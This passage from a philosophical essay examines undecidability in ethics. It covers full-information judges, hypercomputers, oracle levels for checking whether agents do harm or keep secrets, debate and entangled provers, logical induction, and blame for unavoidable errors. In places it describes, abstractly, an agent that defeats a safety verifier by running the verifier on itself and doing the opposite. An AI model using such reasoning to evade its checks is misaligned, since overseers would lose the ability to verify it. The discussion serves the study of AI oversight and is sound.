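In papers published between 1988 and 1995, David Velleman, Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb argued that nobody could have the perfect forecast that full-information accounts require. Sobel's example is a first kiss. To know exactly what each of her possible first kisses would be like, a woman would have to experience each one as someone who had never kissed anybody, which she can't do after the first. If this is right, the description of a fully informed judge is incoherent, and more computing power would not help.

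One reply is to let the judge forget each kiss before the next. But she eventually has to compare them, and someone who remembers a hundred first kisses isn't in the position of someone having her first. Defenders can also weaken the requirement to something like Lewis's, which asks only for accurate imagination. It is unclear whether a person can accurately imagine lacking an experience she has had, though novelists seem to do it fairly well. Sobel, who raised the objection, still regards informed-desire accounts as the most plausible theory of well-being available.

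The order in which the judge learns things causes a related problem. Sobel describes a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream, in which the taster cleanses her palate between flavours and the order varies, so that earlier tastes don't bias the result. There may be no similar way to clear the influence of a persuasive argument. A judge who heard the case for egoism before the case for altruism might settle on one verdict, but she might have settled just as firmly on another if she had heard them in the opposite order. The theory therefore needs her to reach the same verdict in every order. If there are infinitely many considerations, this claim covers every infinite order in which she could meet them, and deciding whether it is true is in general harder than any problem in the arithmetical hierarchy.

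### Whether her verdicts have authority

Rosati also questioned why a fully informed person's preferences should count for the ordinary person she started as. Acquiring the information might change her so much that she would be closer to a stranger than to an adviser. In 2005, David Enoch argued that improving the judge makes sense if she is tracking a truth that is independent of her, but not if her attitudes make things good. Similarly, charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and the battery wouldn't matter.

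Sobel replies to Enoch that a desire based on a false picture isn't for the thing as it is. Someone who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they would make each other miserable, wants a marriage she couldn't have with him. Information corrects the picture, and the desire that remains is still hers. Sobel adds that it would be strange to refuse to ask local people about restaurants on the grounds that the resulting desires would be threateningly alien.

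This is a convincing defence of giving the judge facts about her options. It also requires more computing power than it first appears to, because the facts about releasing an agent include whether the agent will ever do harm, so the judge needs the answers to halting questions. The restaurant example is less helpful against Rosati, because a visitor who takes a local's advice has learned only one or two facts. Someone who knew every truth of arithmetic and could vividly imagine every possible life would have changed far more, and the ordinary person might not be able to understand her reasons.

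Christiano's H raises the same doubt, even though she starts out as an ordinary person. Christiano acknowledged that she would soon realise she was in a hypothetical situation, and that this might change her views about whether people in hypothetical situations matter morally. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that someone has to choose whose brain to model, at what age and in what surroundings. Even whether to model hunger is a moral choice. One reason to leave it out is that hungry people think less clearly and are less generous, but a judge who had never been hungry might lack sympathy for those who are.

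These choices would matter less if almost every starting point led to the same verdicts. The essay allows that almost every starting point might eventually lead to the best values, but says this is too uncertain to bet the future on. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky argues that someone with no moral knowledge would have no reason to think one procedure more likely than another to compute morality. People do have some moral knowledge, and they can use it to reject a judge who is cruel or easily bored. But they are then relying on their own moral judgement to choose the judge, who may inherit any serious mistakes in it.

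## What a machine stronger than a Turing machine would change

An ideal judge who knew every consequence of some modest axioms of arithmetic could tell whether any program halts, but no such judge exists. Some philosophers and physicists have asked whether a machine could do the same. They call it a hypercomputer because it would compute something no Turing machine can. If one were possible, people might be able to answer some undecidable moral questions.

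### The main proposals

Turing described the oldest kind of machine stronger than a Turing machine, the oracle machine, in 1939. It is a Turing machine that can query an oracle at any step and immediately get the correct answer. Turing did not explain how an oracle might work, except to say that it could not be a machine. The philosopher Jack Copeland has read the paper as an early plan for hypercomputation. The logician Martin Davis disagreed, saying that Turing introduced oracle machines "simply to solve a specific technical problem" (quoted in Cooper 2006, *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect*). Turing's remark that an oracle could not be a machine suggests that Davis was right.

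An accelerating machine, or Zeno machine, takes half a second for its first step, a quarter of a second for the next, an eighth for the one after that, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in one second. One could find out whether an agent ever does harm by having the machine simulate the agent and switch on a lamp if harm occurs, then checking the lamp after one second.

Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, argues that the harm lamp wouldn't provide an answer. In 1954 James Thomson imagined someone switching a lamp on and off infinitely many times within a fixed period. Paul Benacerraf pointed out that this description covers every moment before the period ends but doesn't determine whether the lamp is on afterwards. Müller thinks the harm lamp has the same gap. One could add a rule that a lamp stays as the machine left it, but then a lamp that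 flickers forever would also have to end up on or off, and neither outcome makes sense.

This argument seems too hasty, because the harm lamp changes at most once. If it comes on, it stays on. A lamp that flickers forever can count as giving no answer, like an ordinary program that never halts.

The physical difficulty is more serious. During the 35th step, light travels less than a centimetre, so a signal could not cross an ordinary chip in time. By the 62nd step, the machine's working parts would have to be smaller than an atom.

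Infinite-time Turing machines, which Joel David Hamkins and Andy Lewis presented in 2000, have a rule for what happens after infinitely many steps. The head returns to the start of the tape, and each square shows 1 if it settled on 1 or kept returning to 1 without end, and 0 otherwise. The machine then carries on computing. If the machine simulates an agent, it can write a 1 on a certain square each time the agent does harm, then reset the square to 0. After infinitely many steps, the square shows 1 if the agent did harm infinitely often and 0 if it did harm only finitely many times.

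Nobody proposes building an infinite-time Turing machine. Davis's *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation* (2004) quotes an exchange from that year in which the philosopher Toby Ord distinguished the mathematical study of such machines from the question of whether physics allows them. Ord considered the mathematics as secure as ordinary computability theory.

The most serious physical proposal uses general relativity. Clocks that take different paths between the same two events can measure different amounts of time. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, which takes its name from David Malament and Mark Hogarth, a computer can follow a path that lasts forever by its own clock, while an observer waits only a finite time and then has the computer's entire path in her past. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, describe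 how this would solve the halting problem:

1. Send an ordinary computer along the endless path, running the program in question.
2. Have it send a signal if the program halts.
3. The observer travels to the point from which the whole path lies in her past.
4. If a signal has reached her, the program halts. If none has, it never does.

The equations of general relativity allow such spacetimes, including anti-de Sitter space, which has a negative cosmological constant, and the interiors of some rotating, charged black holes. Shagrir and Pitowsky (2003), in *Physical hypercomputation and the Church-Turing thesis*, argue that a device of this kind would not refute the Church–Turing thesis, which is about what people can calculate by rote. The device might still refute the logician Robin Gandy's claim that no machine can compute more than a Turing machine.

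### Whether physics allows them

*Can somebody explain this to me?*, an online discussion of hypercomputation, contains a short argument that hypercomputation is impossible if four things are true:

- The laws of physics are computable.
- They cover everything that happens.
- The state of the world at one moment determines its state at all other times.
- Measurements of finite precision at that moment are enough to predict the rest.

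If all four held, a Turing machine could simulate any hypercomputer from its starting state and compute everything the hypercomputer can, which contradicts the definition of a hypercomputer. A proposal for hypercomputation therefore requires at least one of the four to be false.

Proposals for analogue computers usually drop the requirement of finite precision. Suppose the length of a rod in metres, written in binary, has a 1 in the nth place after the point if program n halts and a 0 if it doesn't. Anyone who could measure the rod perfectly could tell whether any given program halts. But reading the 34th digit would require measuring the rod to within less than the width of an atom, and nobody could cut the rod to the right length without already knowing which programs halt.

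Davis made this kind of objection in "The Myth of Hypercomputation" (2004). He argued that many of the proposals show only that a machine can produce uncomputable outputs if given uncomputable inputs, and that no accepted physical theory can deal with infinitely precise numbers. Teuscher and Sipper add in *Hypercomputation* (2002) that noise would disturb an analogue computation even if its parts were perfect.

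A quantum proposal has a different weakness, because its running time is unknown. Syropoulos (2009), in *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation*, defends Tien Kieu's method for deciding whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, a problem as hard as the halting problem. The method changes a quantum system slowly, so that it ends in a state that reveals the answer. Unless the user knows how slowly to change the system, the method is not much help for a decision that has to be made today. Warren Smith published objections to the method, which Kieu disputes.

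Malament–Hogarth computers don't need infinitely precise measurements, but they conflict with the third assumption, because the state of a Malament–Hogarth spacetime at one moment doesn't determine everything that happens in it. According to the strong form of Roger Penrose's cosmic censorship hypothesis, no physically reasonable spacetime has this property. *The Computational Status of Physics* (2008) reports that defenders of these computers have turned to slowly rotating, uncharged black holes, where they think the objection no longer applies.

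The answer would also be hard to use. According to *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014), the programmer has to cross the black hole's horizon to receive it. Defenders reply that she could survive. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) notes that tidal forces inside a slowly rotating black hole are negligible and that she could avoid the singularity forever. But she could not send the answer out, so a railway outside the black hole could not use it to decide whether to release an engineer. The observer could stay outside in anti-de Sitter space, but that requires a negative cosmological constant, and astronomical observations suggest that our universe has a positive one.

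Endless time is also useless without endless memory, because a computer with finite memory eventually halts or starts to repeat itself. One contributor to the online discussion adds that a working computer gives off heat, and that the observer would receive an infinite amount of it in a finite time. Another replies that the second law of thermodynamics, which requires this heat, is not fundamental, and that a universe with carefully arranged initial conditions could avoid it. This defence may make the device consistent with the basic laws of physics, but it also makes the device extremely unlikely.

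Borsten and Kim argue that quantum effects rule out the infinite speed-up. Their simplest case is the twin paradox. An observer who accelerates away from a computer and later meets it again has aged less than the computer, so it has run for longer than she has waited. But an accelerating observer also feels heat, an effect William Unruh predicted. If she can survive temperatures up to T and experiences a time τ, the speed-up factor α satisfies ln α ≤ πTτ, in units where the relevant physical constants equal 1. They find similar limits in several other spacetimes.

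At room temperature, the limit on the speed-up factor for one second of the observer's time has more than 50 trillion digits, though to reach it she would need more than 10²¹ times the acceleration of a falling stone. But the limit is always finite, and the halting problem requires an infinite speed-up. Borsten and Kim's argument leaves out minds that consist purely of information. Such a mind, if it existed, could be sent as a light signal and might experience no time on the way.

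All this makes the physical Church–Turing thesis likely, but nobody has proved it. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) notes that nobody has shown that any proposed hypercomputer is physically possible, but it gives the Church–Turing thesis as the reason, which assumes the point in dispute. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, distinguish a modest thesis about physical computers, a bold one about all physical systems, and a super-bold one that also covers questions about what a system will ever do. The survey *The Church-Turing Thesis* concludes that nobody yet knows whether any of the three is true.

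### What each oracle would settle

Someone with a halting oracle could determine whether an ordinary agent ever does harm. She would write a program that simulates the agent and halts at the first harmful act, then use the oracle to determine whether the program halts.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, who must check that each program follows three rules: never open the safe, never let a published report depend on a secret, and eventually answer every customer. A halting oracle would let the gatekeeper decide every case of the first rule, but not every case of the other two.

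The rule that every customer must eventually get an answer shows why. For any one customer, the oracle can determine whether an answer will ever come, but there are infinitely many possible customers. A program can consult the oracle about each customer in turn and halt if it finds one who never gets an answer. The agent obeys the rule exactly when this program never halts. Because the program itself uses a halting oracle, the same oracle can't always predict whether it halts. That takes a second-level oracle, which answers every halting question about machines that have a halting oracle.

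Keeping a secret is just as hard to verify. Suppose the assistant receives one of two confidential memos and its report must read the same in either case. If a line has appeared in one version but not yet in the other, the assistant may have leaked something, or it may only be slow. The rule requires that for every line in one version, there is a time at which the same line appears in the same place in the other. This is a Π2 claim, and Pérez-Acle proves that no simpler classification is possible, so verifying that an agent keeps a secret is in general harder than verifying that it never opens a safe.

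Oracles of the third level and above follow the same pattern. For agents and judges that an ordinary program can simulate, the table gives the weakest oracle that would settle every case of each question.

| Question | Level | Oracle needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does this agent ever do harm? | Σ1 | Halting oracle |
| Which verdict does this judge eventually keep, if she settles on one? | Both Σ2 and Π2 | Halting oracle |
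| Does this agent answer every question eventually? | Π2 | Second-level oracle |
| Does this agent reform for good, doing harm only finitely often? | Σ2 | Second-level oracle |
| Does this agent's report keep a secret? | Π2 | Second-level oracle |
| Does this judge settle on every question? | Π3 | Third-level oracle |
| Is this statement of arithmetic true? | No single level | All finite levels together |

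The last row needs every level because a statement of arithmetic can alternate between "for all" and "there exists" any number of times. *The Computational Status of Physics* describes Hogarth's matching series of spacetime computers. The nth kind decides the statements at level n, and a further kind decides all of arithmetic.

Infinite-time Turing machines can go further and could determine, for example, whether an ideal judge would reach the same verdict regardless of the order in which she encountered infinitely many considerations. But none of these machines could compute a complete ranking of infinite futures that satisfies anonymity and the Pareto principle. Zame showed that any such ranking yields a non-measurable set, and every set these machines can decide is measurable.

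An oracle also can't correct a bad specification. If the designers of the smart home had used a halting oracle to check whether their program ever violated the doctrine of double effect, the result would have been correct, but the home would still have left people in a fire.

### The limit returns

A verifier with a halting oracle works only for agents that don't have one. If a verifier V uses a halting oracle, an agent with the same oracle can run V on its own program and do the opposite of what V predicts, just as an ordinary agent can defeat an ordinary verifier. So V cannot be right about every agent that has the oracle.

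A second-level oracle could judge G correctly, but it could not correctly judge every agent that has a second-level oracle itself. The same argument applies to any oracle, and infinite-time Turing machines likewise have a halting problem that none of them can solve. Pérez-Acle concludes that a halting oracle raises the limit by exactly one level.

This argument proves only that no machine can solve the halting problem for machines of its own kind, though some critics have tried to use it to prove that hypercomputation is contradictory. Cooper quotes Philip Welch's remark that logical proofs of this sort "may be akin to proofs that fairies are logically impossible". Syropoulos accepts the narrower conclusion for one of his favourite examples, a machine that keeps revising its guesses. The machine eventually gives the right answer about whether any ordinary program halts, but it may not be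 able to do so for machines like itself.

A verifier has to be more powerful than the agents it checks, and has to stay that way. A program that can read a halting oracle's answers can do more than an ordinary program, and the oracle cannot decide in general whether such a program halts. A regulator with a halting oracle would therefore have to keep the agents she was judging away from it, and from anyone who might pass on its answers. If it were physically possible for regulators to build such a device, a villain could presumably build one too.

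A similar limit applies to real computers. Suppose the rule is only that a program must not open the safe within its first T steps. A gatekeeper can check this by running the program for T steps in a sealed environment. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, because the same trick defeats any checker that finishes well before T steps.

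A similar limit applies to memory, because a checker that is right about every program using up to m bits must itself use nearly m bits or more. In tests on 2.2 million random programs, checkers rarely failed for this reason, so the danger comes mainly from programs designed to defeat them.

### Whether people could trust the answers

In a 1958 textbook, long before he attacked hypercomputation, Davis asked how we could be sure that visitors from space would never hand us an oracle for an uncomputable function. *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation* quotes the passage and also asks how anyone would know that the visitors were telling the truth.

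People could check some of the device's answers. If it reports that a program halts, they can ask it for the number of steps and run the program for that long. This may be impractical, because some Turing machines with only six states run for more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe before they halt. If the device reports that a program never halts, there may be nothing to check. Some programs have a short proof that they run forever, but no system of checkable, finite certificates covers every program that runs forever without also certifying some that halt.

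This is awkward for ethics because people can check the answer that an agent will do harm, but often can't check the answer that it is harmless. A faulty oracle that classified every agent as harmless might go undetected until one of them did something terrible.

This problem is especially plain in the spacetime computer, where the absence of a signal is meant to show that a program never halts. The computer would also send no signal if it broke down after a million years or if its transmitter failed.

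Testing the device on known cases gives only limited evidence that it is a real halting oracle, because an ordinary lookup table could hold the right answers for any finite list of programs. A contributor to *Can somebody explain this to me?* says one would need infinitely many questions to tell a real halting oracle from "a rock with stuff scribbled on it".

Chow (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, a response to Davis's article, points out that this argument seems to prove too much. Finite tests can't prove that a pocket calculator multiplies either, because nobody can test it on every pair of numbers. People trust calculators because they have a good theory of how calculators work, and they could trust an oracle if they had an equally good theory of how it works. This is a fair reply, but anyone who doubts a particular product can work it out by hand, while there may be no way to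 check a particular "never halts".

Chow illustrates the difficulty with a thought experiment. A user asks a supposed oracle whether a program halts if it searches for a contradiction in ZFC plus an axiom that some enormous infinite set exists. The device prints "no". The user might conclude that the axioms are consistent. If she already believed that, she might instead take the answer as evidence that the device works. Or she might conclude nothing.

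Her conclusion should depend on what she trusted beforehand. If the physics behind the device were as well tested as the physics of calculators, its answer would be some evidence for the axioms. If she knew only that strangers had given it to her, the same answer would be very weak evidence, since a device that always printed "no" would have given it too.

Even an oracle that nobody fully trusted could help people find proofs. They could ask it whether a search for a proof that an agent is harmless would succeed. If it answered "yes", they could run the search and check the proof without relying on the oracle. This would save them from looking for proofs that don't exist. The method doesn't help with harmless agents whose harmlessness can't be proved.

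### Two witnesses who cannot confer

A judge who can't solve a problem herself may still be able to learn the answer by questioning others. A striking result of this kind is MIP* = RE, which Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved in 2020. *MIPco=coRE* (Lin, 2025) explains it and proves a companion result.

The judge is an ordinary computer with limited time. It questions two "provers", who have unlimited computing power and may be lying. They can agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the questions begin. They do share quantum entanglement, which lets them coordinate their answers in ways that no ordinary plan could, without sending messages. To find out whether a program halts, the judge proceeds like this:

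1. It turns the program into a game, which consists of questions for each prover and a rule for which pairs of answers win.
2. It picks a pair of questions at random and sends one to each prover.
3. It checks whether their answers win.

The provers have a strategy that always wins if the program halts, but if it never halts, they win less than half the time whatever strategy they use. Someone who sees them win 20 games in a row, each with fresh questions, can be very confident that the program halts, because the chance of such a streak would be below one in a million if it didn't.

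With the help of two provers who share entanglement, a judge with little time can confirm that an agent will eventually do harm, even if the harm would come only after more steps than anyone could run. Without entanglement, two provers can convince such a judge only of claims that an ordinary computer could settle in a finite, though perhaps enormous, amount of time.

MIP* = RE doesn't give the judge a halting oracle. If the provers lose, the judge can't tell whether the program never halts or the provers played badly. Since the theorem covers only semi-decidable claims, for some harmless agents the provers can't convince the judge this way that the agent is harmless.

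Lin's companion result reverses this. Physicists describe entanglement mathematically in two ways. In the usual description, each prover has a separate quantum system, and the two systems can be entangled. In the more general one, both provers measure a single system, and the order of their measurements makes no difference. Lin proves that under the general description, the claims that provers can establish, such as "this program never halts", are those whose denials are semi-decidable. Two provers could then convince a judge that a harmless agent is harmless.

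Probably no one could take advantage of this. The two descriptions agree whenever the entangled system is finite, so for some programs that never halt, provers with any finite amount of entanglement would often lose. Lin notes that a known game could in theory reveal which description fits our universe, but it has around 10²⁰ possible questions and answers, far too many for an experiment.

### Debates

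The two provers work together, but a judge can also learn from two opponents in a debate. The opponents take turns making statements, and the judge then decides who has won. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts a debate as successful if the honest side can always force the right result, whatever the other side does. This means that for every statement by the opponent there exists a good reply, for every response to that reply there exists another, and so on. The arithmetical hierarchy is defined by the same alternation of "for all" and "there exists".

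Suppose each round is one statement, which can be as long as the speaker likes but must be finite, and the judge is a program that always halts. A debate with k rounds can then settle any claim at level k:

- With one round, a prosecutor can establish that an agent does harm by naming the step at which it does so. The judge runs the agent up to that step.
- With two rounds, a defender can establish that an agent answers every question. The opponent names a question, the defender names the step at which the answer appears, and the judge checks.
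- With three rounds, a defender can establish that an ideal moral judge settles on every question. The opponent names a question, the defender names a stage of her reflection, and the opponent has to name a later stage at which her verdict changes.

The judge never needs an oracle, because the final check is always a finite calculation. No debate with k rounds can settle a claim above level k, because anything it settles has the form of a level-k claim.

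The debaters, however, may need abilities that no program has. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the original proposal for training AI systems by debate gives the judge limited time but the debaters unlimited computing power. When statements can be of any length, even unlimited time is not enough for the debaters. To prove that an agent has reformed for good, the defender has to name a point after which it does no more harm, and no algorithm can find such a point for every agent that has one. If she names one too early, her opponent can cite a later harmful act, and the judge will rule against an agent that does reform.

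## Whether there can be a duty that no procedure identifies

If neither a debate between two sides nor any other method is sure to reveal whether an act is right, someone might doubt that the question has an answer.

Suppose the man guarding the engineer in the railway case can work out only what a program could. The left button releases her, and the right one keeps her in custody. He should release her if and only if her software never does harm, so no method he could use picks the correct button for every program she might have written. One button is correct for the program she actually wrote, but he may have no reliable way to tell which.

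### Realists, constructivists and evidence

A moral realist can say that if the software is harmless, the guard ought to press the left button, whether or not anyone could find this out. Sorensen (1995), in *Unknowable Obligations*, defends such duties with a simpler case. One button will save the city of Greensboro, another will destroy it, and doing nothing will destroy it too. You can't know which button is which, but Sorensen says you ought to push the one that saves the city. The guard's case is, if anything, easier for the realist, because the guard has all the code, which already determines whether it does harm, while in Greensboro you don't know how the buttons are wired. As a contributor to *Does the Utility Function Halt?* puts it, "A utility function is a function, not a program", so it can assign values that no program calculates.

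A moral constructivist holds that an act is right because a correct procedure of reasoning would approve it, and that there is no separate fact for the procedure to discover. John Rawls, for example, took the principles of justice to be the ones people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. If the procedure never reaches a verdict on the engineer, a constructivist may have to say the question has no answer.

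This is hard to accept here. Any sensible procedure would test the software on longer and longer sequences of signals, and would eventually find any harm it could do. So if the procedure never reaches a verdict, the software is harmless and no trolley will ever hit the workmen. It would be strange if there were then no answer to whether the guard should let her go.

A constructivist can avoid this by using the procedure to choose principles instead of judging cases. The procedure might quickly select the principle "release her exactly when her software is harmless", which then settles the case, as it does for the realist. The constructivist could also be a constructivist about mathematics, like L. E. J. Brouwer, and refuse to assume that every program either does harm at some point or never does. But even in Brouwer's logic, nobody can consistently claim that neither is true of a program,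 because denying that it does harm already means accepting that it doesn't. So even this constructivist can't say that the question has no answer.

Other philosophers hold that a person's duty depends on her evidence. The best-known argument for this is Frank Jackson's case of a doctor with three drugs, which Feldman (2006) retells with numbers in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*. Drug B is certain to cure the patient but with some side effects, an outcome worth +75. One of drugs A and C will cure him perfectly (+100) and the other will kill him (−100), but the doctor can't tell which is which. If each is equally likely to be the cure, the expected value of either is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0, so she should prescribe B. Yet if she ought to do whatever is actually best, she knows that prescribing B is wrong. A realist can reply that B is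 the sensible choice and that she would deserve no blame for it, but most people would say that she ought to prescribe B.

Tying duty to evidence doesn't remove undecidability by itself, because the guard's evidence includes the code. If that evidence counts as supporting everything that follows from the code by ordinary arithmetic, his duty is as undecidable as before. To remove the undecidability, his duty has to depend on what he can work out by six o'clock, which is computable because one could simulate him until then.

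### Which "can" the argument needs

Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can": nobody has a duty to do what she can't do. This suggests an argument against the realist:

1. If the guard ought to press the correct button whatever program the engineer has written, then he can.
2. No algorithm picks the correct button for every program, and he can't do better than an algorithm.
3. So he can't press the correct button whatever she has written.
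4. So it is not true that he ought to.

In one sense he can press the correct button, since both buttons work and nothing stops him from pressing either. But he has no method that leads him to the correct button for every program. The argument therefore works only if "ought" implies being able to identify the right act reliably, which is a much stronger principle than one requiring only that he be able to perform it.

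In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, Howard-Snyder (1997) says that she can't beat the chess champion Anatoly Karpov, although she can make each of the moves that would beat him. On her account, a person can do something only if trying to do it would make success significantly more likely. People usually can't produce the best possible consequences in this sense, so she concludes that they have no duty to.

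A consequentialist can reply that if something important depends on the game, the beginner's duty is to move this pawn and then that knight, and she can do both. These moves are her duty because they have the best consequences, but that reason isn't a further instruction for her to follow. A published comment on *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism* calls limiting the theory to acts people can perform its chief defence, though it argues that related objections discredit the theory anyway. Vuko Andrić similarly argues that the reasons for accepting "ought implies can" also count against a duty to make moves like these. He seems right, at least about fairness. If it is unfair to demand that a beginner beat Karpov, it is hardly fairer to demand the exact moves that would win.

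Undecidability adds little to this argument. Chess has finitely many positions, so an algorithm could play it perfectly, but that doesn't help the beginner. If she has no duty to beat Karpov, then ordinary ignorance is enough to cancel a duty, and it will explain most cases in which people fail to identify an act. Undecidability also doesn't show that the guard can't judge the particular software he is given, which may be ten lines that are obviously safe.

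In *Sorensen on Unknowable Obligations*, Sider (1995) instead defends a principle about knowledge, Access, on which an act is obligatory only if the agent can know that it is. He supports Access by noting that "I had no way of knowing" seems a good excuse for someone who presses the wrong button in Greensboro. He is more confident of the matching principle about blame, on which an act is blameworthy only if the agent could have known that it would be.

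Access has an odd result for the guard. Suppose a program could list everything he could ever come to know about software. Then some software is harmless although he can't know that it is. If the engineer delivers software of this kind, Access implies that he has no duty to release her, and he has no duty to hold her either, since the software is harmless. Howard-Snyder accepts that in rare cases there may be nothing a person ought to do, as when someone is completely paralysed. But the guard could never discover that he was in such a case. If the software did harm, he could eventually find out by testing it. So if he knew that he could never learn whether it was harmless, he would know that it was, and would have a duty to release her after all.

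### A standard without a method

Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that people who reject utilitarianism because it is hard to apply confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for deciding what to do. For comparison, it is correct to say that what makes a lottery ticket a winner is that its number comes up, but this doesn't help anyone choose which ticket to buy.

The distinction protects utilitarianism from being refuted by undecidability. "An act is right if no alternative has better consequences" can be true even if no algorithm can apply it to every case. But people still need some basis for acting. A contributor to *Does the Utility Function Halt?* imagines someone who wants to put rocks into piles whose sizes correspond to programs that never halt. She will actually make piles whose sizes correspond to programs she thinks never halt.

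Utilitarians therefore usually add a decision procedure. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls such views, including Hare's, indirect utilitarianism. One suggestion is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, but Feldman argues that this is even harder than finding the act with the best actual consequences. A real doctor in the United States could prescribe any of at least 24,000 drugs, which makes about 288 million possible pairs. No doctor could finish listing these options, and for each one she would also have to list every outcome that her evidence leaves open, with its value and probability.

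Feldman is right about the full calculation, which nobody attempts. A doctor who considers four options has already used some other method to dismiss the rest. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure made up mostly of rules. *The Cluelessness Objection* suggests that relying on heuristics may be the best way to promote expected value.

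A utilitarian might then tell the guard to follow the best procedure, but there may not be one. Any method that always gives him an answer is wrong about some program, and he could improve it by adding that program to a list of exceptions. The new method is right wherever the old one was and in one more case, but it is still wrong about some other program, so he could improve it again in the same way.

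The difficulty disappears if the guard has limited memory, because there are then only finitely many methods he could store, and at least one of them is unbeaten. This supports Stenseke's suggestion that, for an agent with given resources, some way of guiding action achieves the most moral value. Part of Stenseke's "Moral Tractability Thesis" is that a theory meant to guide people should set them only problems they can solve. Bales's distinction allows a utilitarian to accept this as a requirement on procedures without giving up her standard of what is right. But she still has to give the guard advice, which the standard alone doesn't provide.

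### Probabilities for mathematical claims

To weigh the risks, the guard needs a probability that the software does harm. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help when the facts are mathematical. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so the laws of probability require a perfectly consistent reasoner to be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. For someone who hasn't calculated the digit, 10% is a more sensible probability.

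Their solution treats probabilities as prices:

1. For each mathematical statement, imagine a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%.
2. Each day, a program that searches for proofs adds to the list of proved statements.
3. Traders buy and sell at the day's prices. A trader is any strategy that a reasonably fast program can carry out.
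4. The prices are acceptable if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner whose prices pass this test a logical inductor, and they describe an algorithm for one. It can't solve the halting problem, but it learns a lot about which programs halt. Suppose someone can quickly write out an endless list of programs, all of which halt. The inductor's probability on day n that the nth program halts approaches 1, even if the programs take too long to run. If the programs provably never halt, the probability approaches 0. If they never halt but the axioms can't prove it, the inductor never becomes certain about any of them, but its probability that the nth program will halt within any computable number of steps still approaches 0. For a guard who mainly cares about harm in the next century, that is nearly as good as knowing that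 the programs never halt.

The guarantees apply only in the long run. One could set every probability to zero on day 23, and the result would still be a logical inductor. A guard with one engineer and one afternoon therefore has no guarantee that today's probability is sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues also say that their algorithm is too inefficient for practical use and isn't a method for making decisions.

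Even good probabilities can lead to bad decisions. Suppose releasing an engineer whose software is harmful loses 900 units of welfare, holding one whose software is harmless loses 100, and correct decisions lose nothing. The guard should then release an engineer when the probability of harm is below 10%, because the expected losses are equal at 10% (0.1 × 900 = 0.9 × 100). Now suppose a new engineer arrives every day, without end. Each engineer's software runs a copy of the guard's inductor and does harm exactly when the inductor puts the probability of that harm below 10% on the day the guard has to decide.

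Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in cases like this the probabilities approach 10%. If the share of harmful programs settles, it settles at 10% too, so the probabilities are accurate on average. Yet the guard releases every engineer whose program is harmful and holds every engineer whose program is harmless. His average loss is 0.1 × 900 + 0.9 × 100 = 180, but it would have been only 90 if he had held everyone. He can fix this by always holding people when the probability is very close to 10%, where his calculation makes the two options almost equally good, but he has to think of that rule himself.

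### Who is to blame for unavoidable mistakes

The buyer of a faulty product can usually claim against the producer, and a soldier who breaks the laws of war can face punishment. Englert and colleagues point out that an autonomous weapon could fit neither case, leaving it unclear whether the producer or the owner is liable. They worry that a government might then dismiss a machine's crime as "an unfortunate yet provably unavoidable exception".

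This excuse misuses the theorem, which doesn't imply that any particular mistake, or even any particular kind of mistake, was unavoidable. The drones that inspect the software of suspicious vehicles, for example, could be designed to fire only after finding an input that makes the software do harm. They would then never destroy a vehicle whose software is harmless, but they would miss some malicious software because they can't search forever. The designers can't avoid both kinds of error, but they can choose which kind to risk, so if their drone destroys a harmless bus, it is because they chose a design that could.

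The decision to use such a machine can also be judged morally. Sider discusses an heir who suspects that a will requires her to give some of her inheritance to charity, and who burns the will without reading it. He accepts that she then has no duty to give, because she can no longer find out what the will required. But she did have a duty not to burn it. If the will had been lost in an accident when she had good reason not to have read it yet, she would have done nothing wrong.

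A company that sells a system nobody can verify, when it could have built one with a proof of safety, is like the heir who burns the will. The company may be unable to predict the system's harmful act, but it could predict that it would be unable to do so. Avoiding finding out whether the system is verifiable does not excuse the company either. Sorensen raised a similar difficulty, that the heir might also keep herself ignorant of her duty not to burn the will, and Sider replied that this evasion would itself be wrong.

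Stenseke suggests asking whether the agent had the time, memory and knowledge that the problem required. If it did, its failure is a reason to hold it responsible. A robot guard that had to judge arbitrary software would easily be excused by this test, and whoever gave it the job would be to blame instead.

Englert and colleagues want the law to identify that person in advance. They propose that every autonomous robot have a registered legal custodian who is responsible if it does wrong, much as cars have registered owners. Producers would have to supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. Each robot would also keep a log of events, signed with a secret key built into its hardware so that nobody could alter the record.

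A custodian who has done nothing blameworthy can still owe compensation, and sometimes that is fair. Using an agent that nobody can verify isn't always wrong. Hospitals employ surgeons without proof that they will never do harm, and an unverifiable diagnostic system might save more patients than the doctors it assists. Some of its mistakes would then be a foreseeable result of a reasonable decision. But someone made that decision on the patients' behalf, and has to be able to justify it to those who were harmed.
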